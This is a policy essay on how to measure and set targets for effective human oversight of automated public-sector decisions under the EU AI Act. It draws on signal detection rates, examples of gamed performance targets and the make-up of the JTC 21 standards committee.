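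Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, matched the Act's duties to practical checks. They divided the checks into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure performance. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. In one of those five, engineers introduce faults to see whether the system copes. Planted errors would test the overseers in a similar way.

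An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that officials took a course on automation bias and that there is a stop button, but cannot confirm that anyone notices mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of actual performance. Tests are more informative, but they need specialists and may have to be repeated whenever the software or the staff change. They suggest using tests where a checklist does not give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

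### Detection rates and false overrides

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like spotting an enemy aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Here the signal is a wrong output from the software. Measuring how well people do requires two rates, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines for signals in general. Applied to oversight, they are

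$$H = \frac{\text{wrong outputs overridden}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{right outputs overridden}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

$H$ is the detection rate, and $F$ is the rate of false overrides.

Suppose that an office's software makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 200 are wrong, and that officials have 500 hours to review them. They could spend three minutes on every decision, or 15 minutes on each of 2,000 decisions chosen from the kinds of case the software has often got wrong. Suppose also that these 2,000 include 150 of the 200 wrong decisions, and that under either plan officials wrongly override 2% of the right decisions they review.

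| | Review everything | Review a chosen fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions caught | 60 | 120 |
| Detection rate, out of all 200 | 30% | 60% |
| Right decisions overridden | 196 | 37 |
| Total overrides | 256 | 157 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 336 | 117 |

An office that reviews a fifth of the decisions catches twice as many mistakes as one that reviews all of them, because its officials have time to read the files. But an inspector who looked only at the review rate or the override rate would prefer the office that reviews everything. Those two rates are the easiest figures to collect, since nobody has to find out which decisions were wrong.

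Reviewing everything even leaves the office with more wrong decisions than the 200 it started with. Officials correct 60 mistakes but make 196 new ones, because there are so many right decisions to override by accident. If $p$ is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $H$ and $F$ refer to the decisions that officials review. When 2% are wrong, officials have to be 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. In the office that reviews everything they are only 15 times as likely. In the chosen fifth, 7.5% of decisions are wrong, so a ratio of about 12 is enough, and the officials there reach 40.

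Better software therefore makes oversight harder. Suppose an update cut the wrong decisions from 200 to 50, and the fifth of cases chosen for review contained about 38 of them. The same officials would catch 30 of the software's mistakes but make about 39 of their own. The office would have to train its officials better, choose cases more carefully or review fewer of them.

Officials can also raise the detection rate just by becoming more suspicious. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the threshold of evidence at which she decides to act. The paper warns that an AI's recommendation can shift this threshold and so change which errors people make. The standard formula for sensitivity is

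$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Officials who catch 30% of wrong decisions and override 2% of right ones have a sensitivity of about 1.5. With the same sensitivity, they could catch 60% by overriding 10% of right decisions, or 980 a month. A target for detection alone would reward them for that, so it needs a limit on false overrides beside it.

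*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for choosing which cases to check. In workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These are the participants' impressions, so they do not show that choosing cases doubles the detection rate.

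AESIA's official advice, however, is usually to have a person validate every decision in high-risk uses, even when there are many. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that human oversight is a separate role, in which a person can correct the process without taking part in every decision. In the example, reviewing the chosen fifth corrects errors better, but it would not suit cases such as evictions if a person ought to judge every one.

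Choosing cases also disadvantages the people whose cases are not chosen, because no official will catch the 50 wrong decisions among the other 8,000. If the software starts making a new kind of mistake, the office may not know to look for it. Checking a random sample of those 8,000 decisions every month would help reveal such a change.

### A test for each ability

An office cannot calculate its detection rate from ordinary records, because it does not know which wrong decisions it missed. Planting errors avoids this, since the tester knows where they are. The other abilities in Article 14(4) need separate tests.

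| Ability | Possible test | What would justify a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Officials predict which of 20 applications the software will get wrong | Evidence that officials with higher scores catch more mistakes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Officials judge planted errors with and without the software's recommendation | The harm from the extra mistakes they miss and the cost of preventing it |
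| Interpret the output | Officials explain what the software's score means in 20 cases | The wrong decisions that follow from a misreading |
| Override or reverse a decision | Officials try to reverse 50 decisions, some already in effect | The harm to an applicant if a correction fails |
| Stop the system safely | A supervisor times an unannounced drill | How soon the harm becomes irreversible |

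The test for automation bias is stricter than the law's wording, which requires only that overseers remain aware of the bias. An official may know about it and still give in to it. Suppose officials spot 80 of 100 wrongful refusals when they work alone, but only 55 when the screen shows the software's recommendation to refuse. The 25-point fall measures the bias. The 20 refusals they missed when working alone have other causes, such as poor training or confusing files.

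Testing oversight under both the provider's and the deployer's conditions would make it easier to divide responsibility between the provider under Article 14 and the deployer under Article 26. For example, a provider could show that well-rested officials with plenty of time catch 80% of planted errors using its screen. If officials in a busy office then catch only 40%, the deployer's working conditions are the likely cause.

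AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could cause a real one. But officials who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. They may also find errors more easily if one case in five is wrong in the test but only one in fifty is wrong in real work. An office could reduce both problems by adding a few invented applications to the ordinary queue and removing them before payment, so that no real applicant could lose benefits because of the test.

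Ordinary logs are not enough to show that an official could have overridden a decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains that a log may record that the system acted without recording whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it. If the software sends a refusal two seconds after making it, an official with the right to override it has no time to do so. A useful record would include who had authority over the decision and how long that person had before it took effect.

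### What would justify a threshold?

The easiest threshold to justify is the time to stop, because it can be based on how the harm happens. Suppose the office sends out eviction notices at 5 p.m., and its monitoring raises the alarm about any fault by 4.40 p.m. Officials then have at least 20 minutes to stop the system, so the limit might be 15 minutes to leave a margin. As with the carbon dioxide boundary, people still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they know what happens if they exceed the limit.

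For planted errors, the office has to compare different kinds of harm. In the office that reviews everything, officials override more than three correct decisions for every mistake they catch. That might be acceptable if each caught mistake saves a family's home and each false override costs the city a month's benefit, but it would not be if the harms were equal. The government has to make and defend that judgement, because signal detection theory only supplies the rates.

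The government also has to compare the benefit of more review with the staff time it takes. Suppose a trial shows that 500 extra hours a month would raise the detection rate from 60% to 70%. That would correct 20 more mistakes, at 25 hours each. If the government thinks a wrong refusal is serious enough to justify 25 hours of work, 60% is too low. It can then consider the next 500 hours in the same way, and stop adding hours when the extra corrections are no longer worth the time or when the money would help applicants more elsewhere.

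Like last year's result, the average of other offices cannot replace this reasoning. If every office catches 30% of mistakes, they can all meet a 30% target without improving.

A pass mark for a comprehension test needs evidence that officials who score higher catch more errors. If those who answer 18 of 20 questions correctly catch no more errors than those who answer 12, a pass mark of 18 would exclude capable people for no benefit. By contrast, a target of 100% is reasonable for the override function, because nobody benefits when an official's correction fails to take effect.

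### The case against numbers

Langer and colleagues note that different uses need different kinds of oversight. A person supervising a self-driving car may have to stay alert for hours, while one supervising hiring software may need training in ethics. A single detection rate for both would be meaningless. This is a good argument against setting one threshold for the whole EU, but each sector or deployer could still publish its own, as governments could for weapons in different settings.

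Some systems also act too quickly for anyone to check their individual decisions. For AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people also exercise oversight in advance, for example by limiting what an agent may do. An auditor could give the agent 100 tasks that would take it outside its limits and count how often the limits hold, since a detection rate would not measure how well oversight in advance works.

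False precision is harder to avoid. If officials catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they score 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the pass mark is 80%, an office whose true rate is exactly 80% would fail 37% of these 20-error tests by chance. If officials catch 160 of 200, the plausible range narrows to 74% to 85%. An office could reach 200 planted errors by combining small tests over a year, and an inspector should respond to a narrow miss by testing again before imposing a penalty.

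Planted errors work best for clear mistakes, such as a wrongly calculated income, because some other mistakes have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. An official who sees one file at a time may also be unable to tell that the software refuses single parents twice as often as other applicants. To look for discrimination, the office has to compare results across groups and state which definition of fairness it is using.

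*Constitutive vs. Corrective* raises the more basic problem that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Researchers can measure how much oversight reduces a risk, but they cannot discover how much reduction is sufficient. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold, as with a speed limit. A town can use evidence about braking distances and injuries to set a limit of 30 km/h outside a school, and drivers then know how fast they may go. The word "effectively" also requires someone to decide how much is enough. If the law leaves that decision to each inspector, the applicants it affects may never learn what it was.

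The strongest objection is that Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, and a detection target of 60% seems to permit the office to fail the other 40% of people who receive wrong decisions. Meeting the target would not help the 80 applicants whose wrong decisions nobody caught, and the office cannot make up for violating their rights by treating other people well.

But a target for the office need not limit what an applicant can claim. She can keep a full right to have her decision corrected, even if the office catches 99% of its mistakes. The 60% is a minimum for how well the office must look for unreported mistakes, and leaving out the number would not help the people the office misses. Where a right requires a particular step in every case, the law can make that step mandatory, as paragraph 5 does for biometric matches.

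## What happens when the rate of human review becomes the target?

An office that finds it too much trouble to plant errors and measure detection rates could make the simpler promise that an official will review every decision. The review rate, the share of automated decisions that a person looks at, comes straight from the software's log. It is also very easy to raise, because the log records a review whenever an official opens a file and clicks "approve", whether or not she read anything.

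### How a useful figure stops being useful

Suppose a researcher compares housing offices before the government sets a target, and finds that those with higher review rates correct more of their software's mistakes, probably because the offices that choose to review more files have more staff or more careful managers. The government then requires every office to review all its decisions. An office that used to spend ten minutes on each of 3,000 files now has to spread the same 500 hours over 10,000, which leaves three minutes for each. Every office reports a rate of 100%, so the researcher can no longer use the rate to tell which offices correct more mistakes.

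This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's failed attempt in the 1980s to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people change their behavior when they know that others will use their data to control them.

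The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar claim in the 1970s, now called Campbell's law. He added that pressure on an indicator also damages the activity it is meant to monitor. In the housing office, officials who once studied the doubtful files now hurry through every file, so the reviews get worse as the review rate rises.

### Eight minutes to reach a patient

English health care is a well-documented case of what people do to meet a target. From 2001, the government published yearly ratings of health organisations, from zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of organisations with no stars could lose their jobs. For ambulance services, the main target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. This target dated from 1996 but counted towards the stars only from 2002.

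Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report how the services' results changed.

| | 2000–2001 | 2004–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Services that reached 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| Worst service's share of category A calls reached within 8 minutes | 42% | 68% |
| Services that reached 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

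The stars did not depend on reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and the services hardly improved on them.

Some of the improvement was false, because about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Normally, slightly fewer calls are answered in the ninth minute than in the eighth, but in some services inspectors found a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it. They used the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict how many calls should have fallen between eight and nine, then compared the prediction with the records. Much of the gain was still real. The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without the star ratings, and their services still reached fewer than 60%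 of these calls in time.

Ambulance services could also look better without altering recorded times. Each service decided what counted as category A, and Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There were also strong allegations that some services moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

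In the most serious case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital eye department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

A target for human review would be easier to game than the ambulance target. A service whose ambulances usually took 20 minutes would have to falsify most of its records to appear to meet it. An official who approves files without reading them doesn't need to falsify anything, because she did open and approve each file. Inspectors using the same method would find nothing wrong with her log, even if none of the improvement was real.

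### One override in a hundred

Poland tried something close to universal human review in 2014, when it introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help they could apply for, and job centres offered little to the roughly 30% of people in the third group. The software was supposed to be advisory, and a clerk could accept or refuse each result, so a person formally had the final say in every case.

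Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. They usually lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to an earlier article published by HIIG, a German institute for internet research.

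A low override rate by itself could mean either that the software is good or that the reviewers are idle. In the invented example below, two offices each make 10,000 decisions and override 1% of them. Officials in one office read the files, while those in the other pick files to override at random so that they appear to be working.

| | Careful office | Idle office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 110 | 1,000 |
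| Wrong decisions overridden | 90 | 10 |
| Right decisions overridden | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 1,080 |

An inspector needs other evidence to tell these offices apart, and in Poland there was plenty. The clerks' reasons for not overriding had nothing to do with the quality of the results. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The state audit office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, for example against single mothers and disabled people. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system used, and the government then agreed to scrap it.

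The override rate may also have missed some of the control that clerks had. To record what kept someone out of work, a clerk had to choose one of 22 answers. A clerk who wanted a different result could have chosen a different answer, and the software would have recorded agreement. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, traces such differences to policy, the organisation, the staff's professional role and the technology. Two offices with the same software and the same review rate may therefore differ greatly in how much control people have.

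A government might try to prevent idleness by requiring a minimum number of overrides, but officials could meet that target without improving any decisions. Suppose the quota is 5%, or 500 overrides. The careful office has only 110 wrong decisions to correct, so its officials would have to overturn at least 390 right ones. They would probably look for changes that make no difference, such as raising a payment by a penny. If the idle office overrode 500 files at random, it would correct 50 mistakes and make 450 new ones, leaving 1,400 wrong decisions instead of 1,080.

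A quota would also not encourage officials to exceed it. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A sensible factory director therefore exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%, to avoid a much harder target the next year. An official who found an unusually large number of mistakes in March would have the same reason to save some for April.

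### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

The Polish clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors, but experiments have found that people also defer to software for other reasons, so better working conditions may not be enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. A rule that only qualified people may review decisions would not have prevented this.

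In another experiment, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in scans. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a review of such studies, which reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with an AI's help. This percentage doesn't show that the AI made them worse overall. If a group made 100 errors without the AI and 60 with it, including 27 from automation bias, the bias would account for 45% of the errors made with the AI even though the AI had reduced the total.

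*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was greater for decisions than for creative tasks. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but where it was not, the combination did better than either alone. The comparison is demanding, because if a doctor makes fewer mistakes with an AI than without it, the result still counts as a loss when the AI alone would make even fewer. Even so, the finding fits the earlier calculation, in which better software made oversight harder.

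Staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This suggests that human review can work, but nobody can tell from the review rate whether an office's staff are more like these screeners or more like the radiologists whom the AI misled.

The person named in the log may not have done the work. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and grade its models' answers. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion article, cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do this. These contractors help train a model rather than review decisions about people, but the same could happen in a housing office. If officials had to write a reason for every approval, they could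 have a chatbot produce 100 plausible ones in a few minutes.

### Who benefits from a reviewer who doesn't review?

Green (2021) identified the general problem before the EU adopted the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. The policies assume people can do this effectively, but he found that the evidence suggests they cannot. He argues that this makes the policies worse than useless, because a government can point to its human reviewers to justify using a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

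The reviewer may then take the blame for the software's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Suppose a city gives an official three minutes to review each file, and the official approves an eviction that the software got wrong. The city can truthfully say that a human made the final decision, but the city chose the software and set the time limit, and the official had little chance of noticing the mistake.

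Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look good. They point out that the law can reward this. Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that adds a human step may escape them. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in February 2025, also excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often companies respond to these incentives.

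European regulators have tried to close this loophole. Official guidelines on the GDPR, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly state that a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to it has no real power to change its results.

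Under these guidelines, a person's presence does not prove control, but an inspector still has to find out what the person does. As a starting point, EDPS suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and design its safeguards accordingly. The Polish government would then have had to show that its clerks were able to act as a safeguard before citing them as one.

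Green's alternative also shifts the burden of proof to public agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case to democratic review. An agency might still get flattering results by testing rested staff on easy cases, so the evidence would need to come from realistic working conditions. But even a weak trial would test whether people catch mistakes, which a review rate of 100% does not.

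### Which remedies are harder to game?

The simplest remedy is a minimum time for each review, such as three minutes. It would rule out the most obvious rubber-stamping, since nobody can judge an application in two seconds. But an official could still open a file, answer her email for three minutes and then approve it. An inspector could look for a spike in review times just after three minutes, as the ambulance inspectors did at eight. The spike might have an innocent explanation, however, because an official who settles an easy case in one minute also has to wait two more. The wait would waste her time and leave less for difficult cases.

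Staffing figures are harder to manipulate than the times in a log. If four officials each work seven hours a day, they have 1,680 minutes in total. If the office reports 1,200 reviews a day, they can spend an average of at most 1.4 minutes on each, whatever times the log records. This calculation can reveal when officials have too little time for careful review, but it can't show whether they use their time well when they have enough.

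Random audits come closer to measuring judgement. Each month, an auditor could take a random 2% of the files that officials approved and decide them again, without seeing the software's recommendation or the official's decision, since the auditor might defer to those too. For 10,000 approved files, 200 audits at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, a tenth of the 500 hours the office spends on review.

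Suppose an official approves 120 wrong decisions in a year without reading them. The chance that the audit includes at least one is $1 - 0.98^{120}$, or about 91%. Finding one would give the auditor a reason to check more of her files, though it wouldn't prove that she wasn't reading them, since careful officials miss some mistakes too. An audit uses real cases rather than planted errors, so it can also find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

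Bevan and Hood recommend this kind of uncertainty. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. An office can publish its audit method and results while keeping the choice of files secret until the audit. Bevan and Hood also want independent checks of the data and unannounced visits, because staff often tell a visitor about problems that do not appear in the figures. A clerk who is afraid to override the software might say so in private but would be unlikely to write it in the log.

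Independent data can expose a problem that doesn't appear in an organisation's own figures. In 2004–2005, English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember their wait, but unlike the hospitals, they had no target to meet. A housing office could similarly ask applicants whether an official had considered the facts they submitted.

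The review rate is most useful alongside a measure of what review is supposed to achieve. Because the eight-minute ambulance target was meant to save people whose hearts had stopped, Bevan and Hamblin propose also recording how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved and this figure did not, someone should ask how the service had achieved its faster times. A housing office could use the share of wrong decisions that remain after review, as estimated by the random audit. If the review rate rises from 30% to 100% and this share stays the same, the extra reviews have not made decisions more accurate.

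Successful appeals would be easier to count, but their number is a poor substitute. Applicants who don't know the software made a mistake will not appeal, and an office could reduce the number by making its appeal form longer.

People can game outcome measures as well. When New York State published death rates for heart surgery, the rates fell dramatically, but researchers found that publishing them gives hospitals a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. An office judged by its remaining mistakes might likewise discourage complicated applications. The auditor would then have to check both how many decisions were wrong and whether the mix of applications had changed.

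England redesigned its ambulance target. The clock had stopped for any approved responder, including a paramedic on a motorbike who could not take the patient to hospital. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that the new system cut the target for the most urgent calls from eight minutes to seven and stopped the clock only when the right vehicle arrived. A housing office could likewise count a review only if the official had the full file, enough time and the authority to change the result. Such reviews would be harder to count, and the reported review rate would probably fall in the first year even if officials worked as before.

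## Who should set targets for human control?

If an office counts a review only when the official had enough time, somebody has to decide how much time is enough. A trial can show how many mistakes an extra hour of checking corrects, but not how many hours are justified when a family could lose its home. A committee of experts, a parliament or an assembly of ordinary citizens could make that judgement. Whoever makes it should understand the systems, have the right to set rules for others, be independent of those who must meet the target, and be able to correct a target that turns out badly.

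| | Expert committee | Parliament | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Members work with the systems | Members vote on everything from fishing to pensions | Members hear witnesses for a few weekends |
| Right to bind others | Nobody elected the members | Voters chose the members and can remove them | A lottery chose the members and voters can't remove them |
| Independence | Many members may work for regulated companies | Companies lobby the members | Few members have a stake, but organisers pick the witnesses |
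| Ability to revise | Can publish a new edition | Can amend the law, often slowly | Usually disbands after reporting |

### How a committee's text gains legal force

For AI, the European Union has given much of this work to experts. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of compliance described earlier. As *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains, a company that follows the standard no longer has to defend each part of its own method.

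CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Ombudsman later investigated a complaint about the committee. In February 2026, during that investigation, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers but do not vote or take part in drafting.

The Commission's checks can matter a great deal. It refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, partly because the standard covers risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a housing office wrongly refuses an applicant and she never appeals, the refusal is a disaster for her but hardly a risk to the office.

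But even a good standard would leave part of human control without a target. The Commission's request covers the duties of providers but not those of deployers, such as the housing offices. The checklist for reviewing drafts also says requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than an operator's competence or resources. A standard could therefore require a screen that shows officials the relevant facts, but it could hardly limit how many files each official handles in a day.

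### Who sits on the committee?

*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who claimed online to take part in JTC 21. It found that 54 of them represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) in January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire that found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform that the public can't read.

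The two counts might differ because they classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count called themselves independent, the industry side would include only the 54 company representatives, or 38%. Outsiders can't check this because the committee's list gives the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Both counts could also be unrepresentative, since one depends on who advertises the work online and the other on who answered the questionnaire.

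Experts join through national bodies, so a company with branches in several countries can also gain influence by joining several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Trade unions can't do this. At an event that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held for committee officers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) pointed out that votes go through the 34 national members and that it doesn't have an expert for each one. It said its right to submit an opinion had "limited teeth".

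The standards bodies can fairly reply that they have opened this committee more than most. CEN-CENELEC claims the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, and that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses had representatives there. ETUC also chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund these groups' work on standards, though ETUC's grant averages only €366,000 a year in total for all the subjects it covers, from machinery to AI.

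Delay has put pressure on this openness. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups and the public can still comment. But if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, there is no final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. A charity that thinks a requirement is too weak may have to wait until then for any change, while companies already rely on the existing version.

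Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission answers that such a rule would exclude people who work for AI providers, who have much of the technical knowledge. Two of the tests conflict here, and publishing members' employers and consultants' clients would ease the conflict without excluding anyone. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president that the lack of transparency was an important issue that still had to be addressed (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

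### Values inside technical clauses

Who sits on the committee matters more because its work is not purely technical. Standards for toys have always involved some judgement about acceptable risk, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that the AI Act is the first law to use technical standards as evidence of respect for fundamental rights.

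Software often gives a confidence level for each result, and a screen can warn the official when that level is low. In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a note on the 2021 proposal, Veale asks whether a confidence level of 80% should trigger a red warning. A standards body that picks the figure makes a value judgement about which applicants get a second look. Veale argues that if it leaves the figure to each company, it has not really set a standard.

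Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call such choices "hard normative questions" and expect standards bodies to avoid them. Their main example is ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. A committee of standards bodies had recommended a standard that organisations could be certified against. A more diverse advisory group, with members from business, labour, environmental groups and developing countries, wanted only guidance. It argued that the standards organisation had no authority to set social obligations and should stay away from issues that only politics can resolve. ISO 26000 was issued as guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

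This history suggests that adding seats is not enough. A broader membership gives a committee a better claim to speak for the public but makes it harder to agree on a number. After nine months, the EU's 52-member expert group on AI ethics likewise could not agree on any use of AI to rule out, and listed "critical concerns" instead.

Laux and colleagues propose that standards specify the tests a company must run and the results it must publish, but leave the thresholds to local decision-makers. A housing software company might have to report how many planted errors officials catch with three minutes per file and with fifteen. The city council could then choose a detection rate and hire enough staff to reach it. Applicants can vote out the council members who make this choice. But the council pays the officials, so it has a reason to choose a low rate. Families in a poor city may also get less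 protection than families in a rich one. A national minimum would limit that difference.

### What a parliament adds

A parliament has the strongest claim to set that minimum. Its members answer to voters, debate in public, and can weigh spending on officials' salaries against spending on schools and hospitals. They can also write exact requirements. EU legislators included a rule in the AI Act that two people must verify a biometric match, and set a target in the Nature Restoration Regulation for restoration measures to cover 20% of land and sea.

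Legislators often choose not to set targets themselves. *Standardised bias?* explains that general, technology-neutral laws let them rely on more agile expert bodies for the details. For the AI Act, however, writing the details has taken about as long as writing the law. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The first request for standards dates from May 2023, and the standards bodies were still aiming for the end of 2026 when they adopted their emergency measures.

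Moving the decision to a parliament would not remove the companies' influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The Dutch research group SOMO reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that five American technology companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate power, and a count of meetings doesn't show who persuaded whom. Still, a lobbyist has to persuade a legislator to change the text, while a company's expert on a committee can help write it. Legislators must also defend the result under their own names.

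The European Parliament keeps some power over standards, but it is hard to use. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, the Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Because legislators chose not to define "effectively" in the law, a legislator who thinks a 60% detection rate is too low would have to show that it falls short of an undefined term.

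### Separating the goal from the means

Central banking divides this work more deliberately. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer argued that a central bank should have instrument independence, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal, but not goal independence, the freedom to choose the goal. In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. The government leaves interest rates to the Bank because ministers who want to win an election may be tempted to keep them too low. It still sets the target itself because how much inflation to accept is a question about whose interests count.

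By this standard, the EU's legislators delegated too much. Requiring "effective" oversight and letting a committee decide what counts as effective is like ordering a central bank to keep inflation "appropriate". Such delegation can work, since the EU treaties require only "price stability" and the European Central Bank itself chose the 2% target. But the people who chose it could not be employees of the commercial banks it affected.

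Under this division, a parliament would set the level of human control, experts would design the measurement, and each office would decide how to reach the level. The weak point is the measurement, because the experts' choice of what to count can determine whether an office meets the target. If parliament set a minimum of 80%, the invented office A would pass if the experts counted only officials' formal authority and fail if they also counted time.

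It would help to change the order of work so that the experts first publish several measures, with the scores of real offices on each, and parliament then adopts a measure and a target number together. If the experts later improved the measure, they would report scores on both the old and new versions for a year. If the new version changed which offices pass, the matter would go back to parliament.

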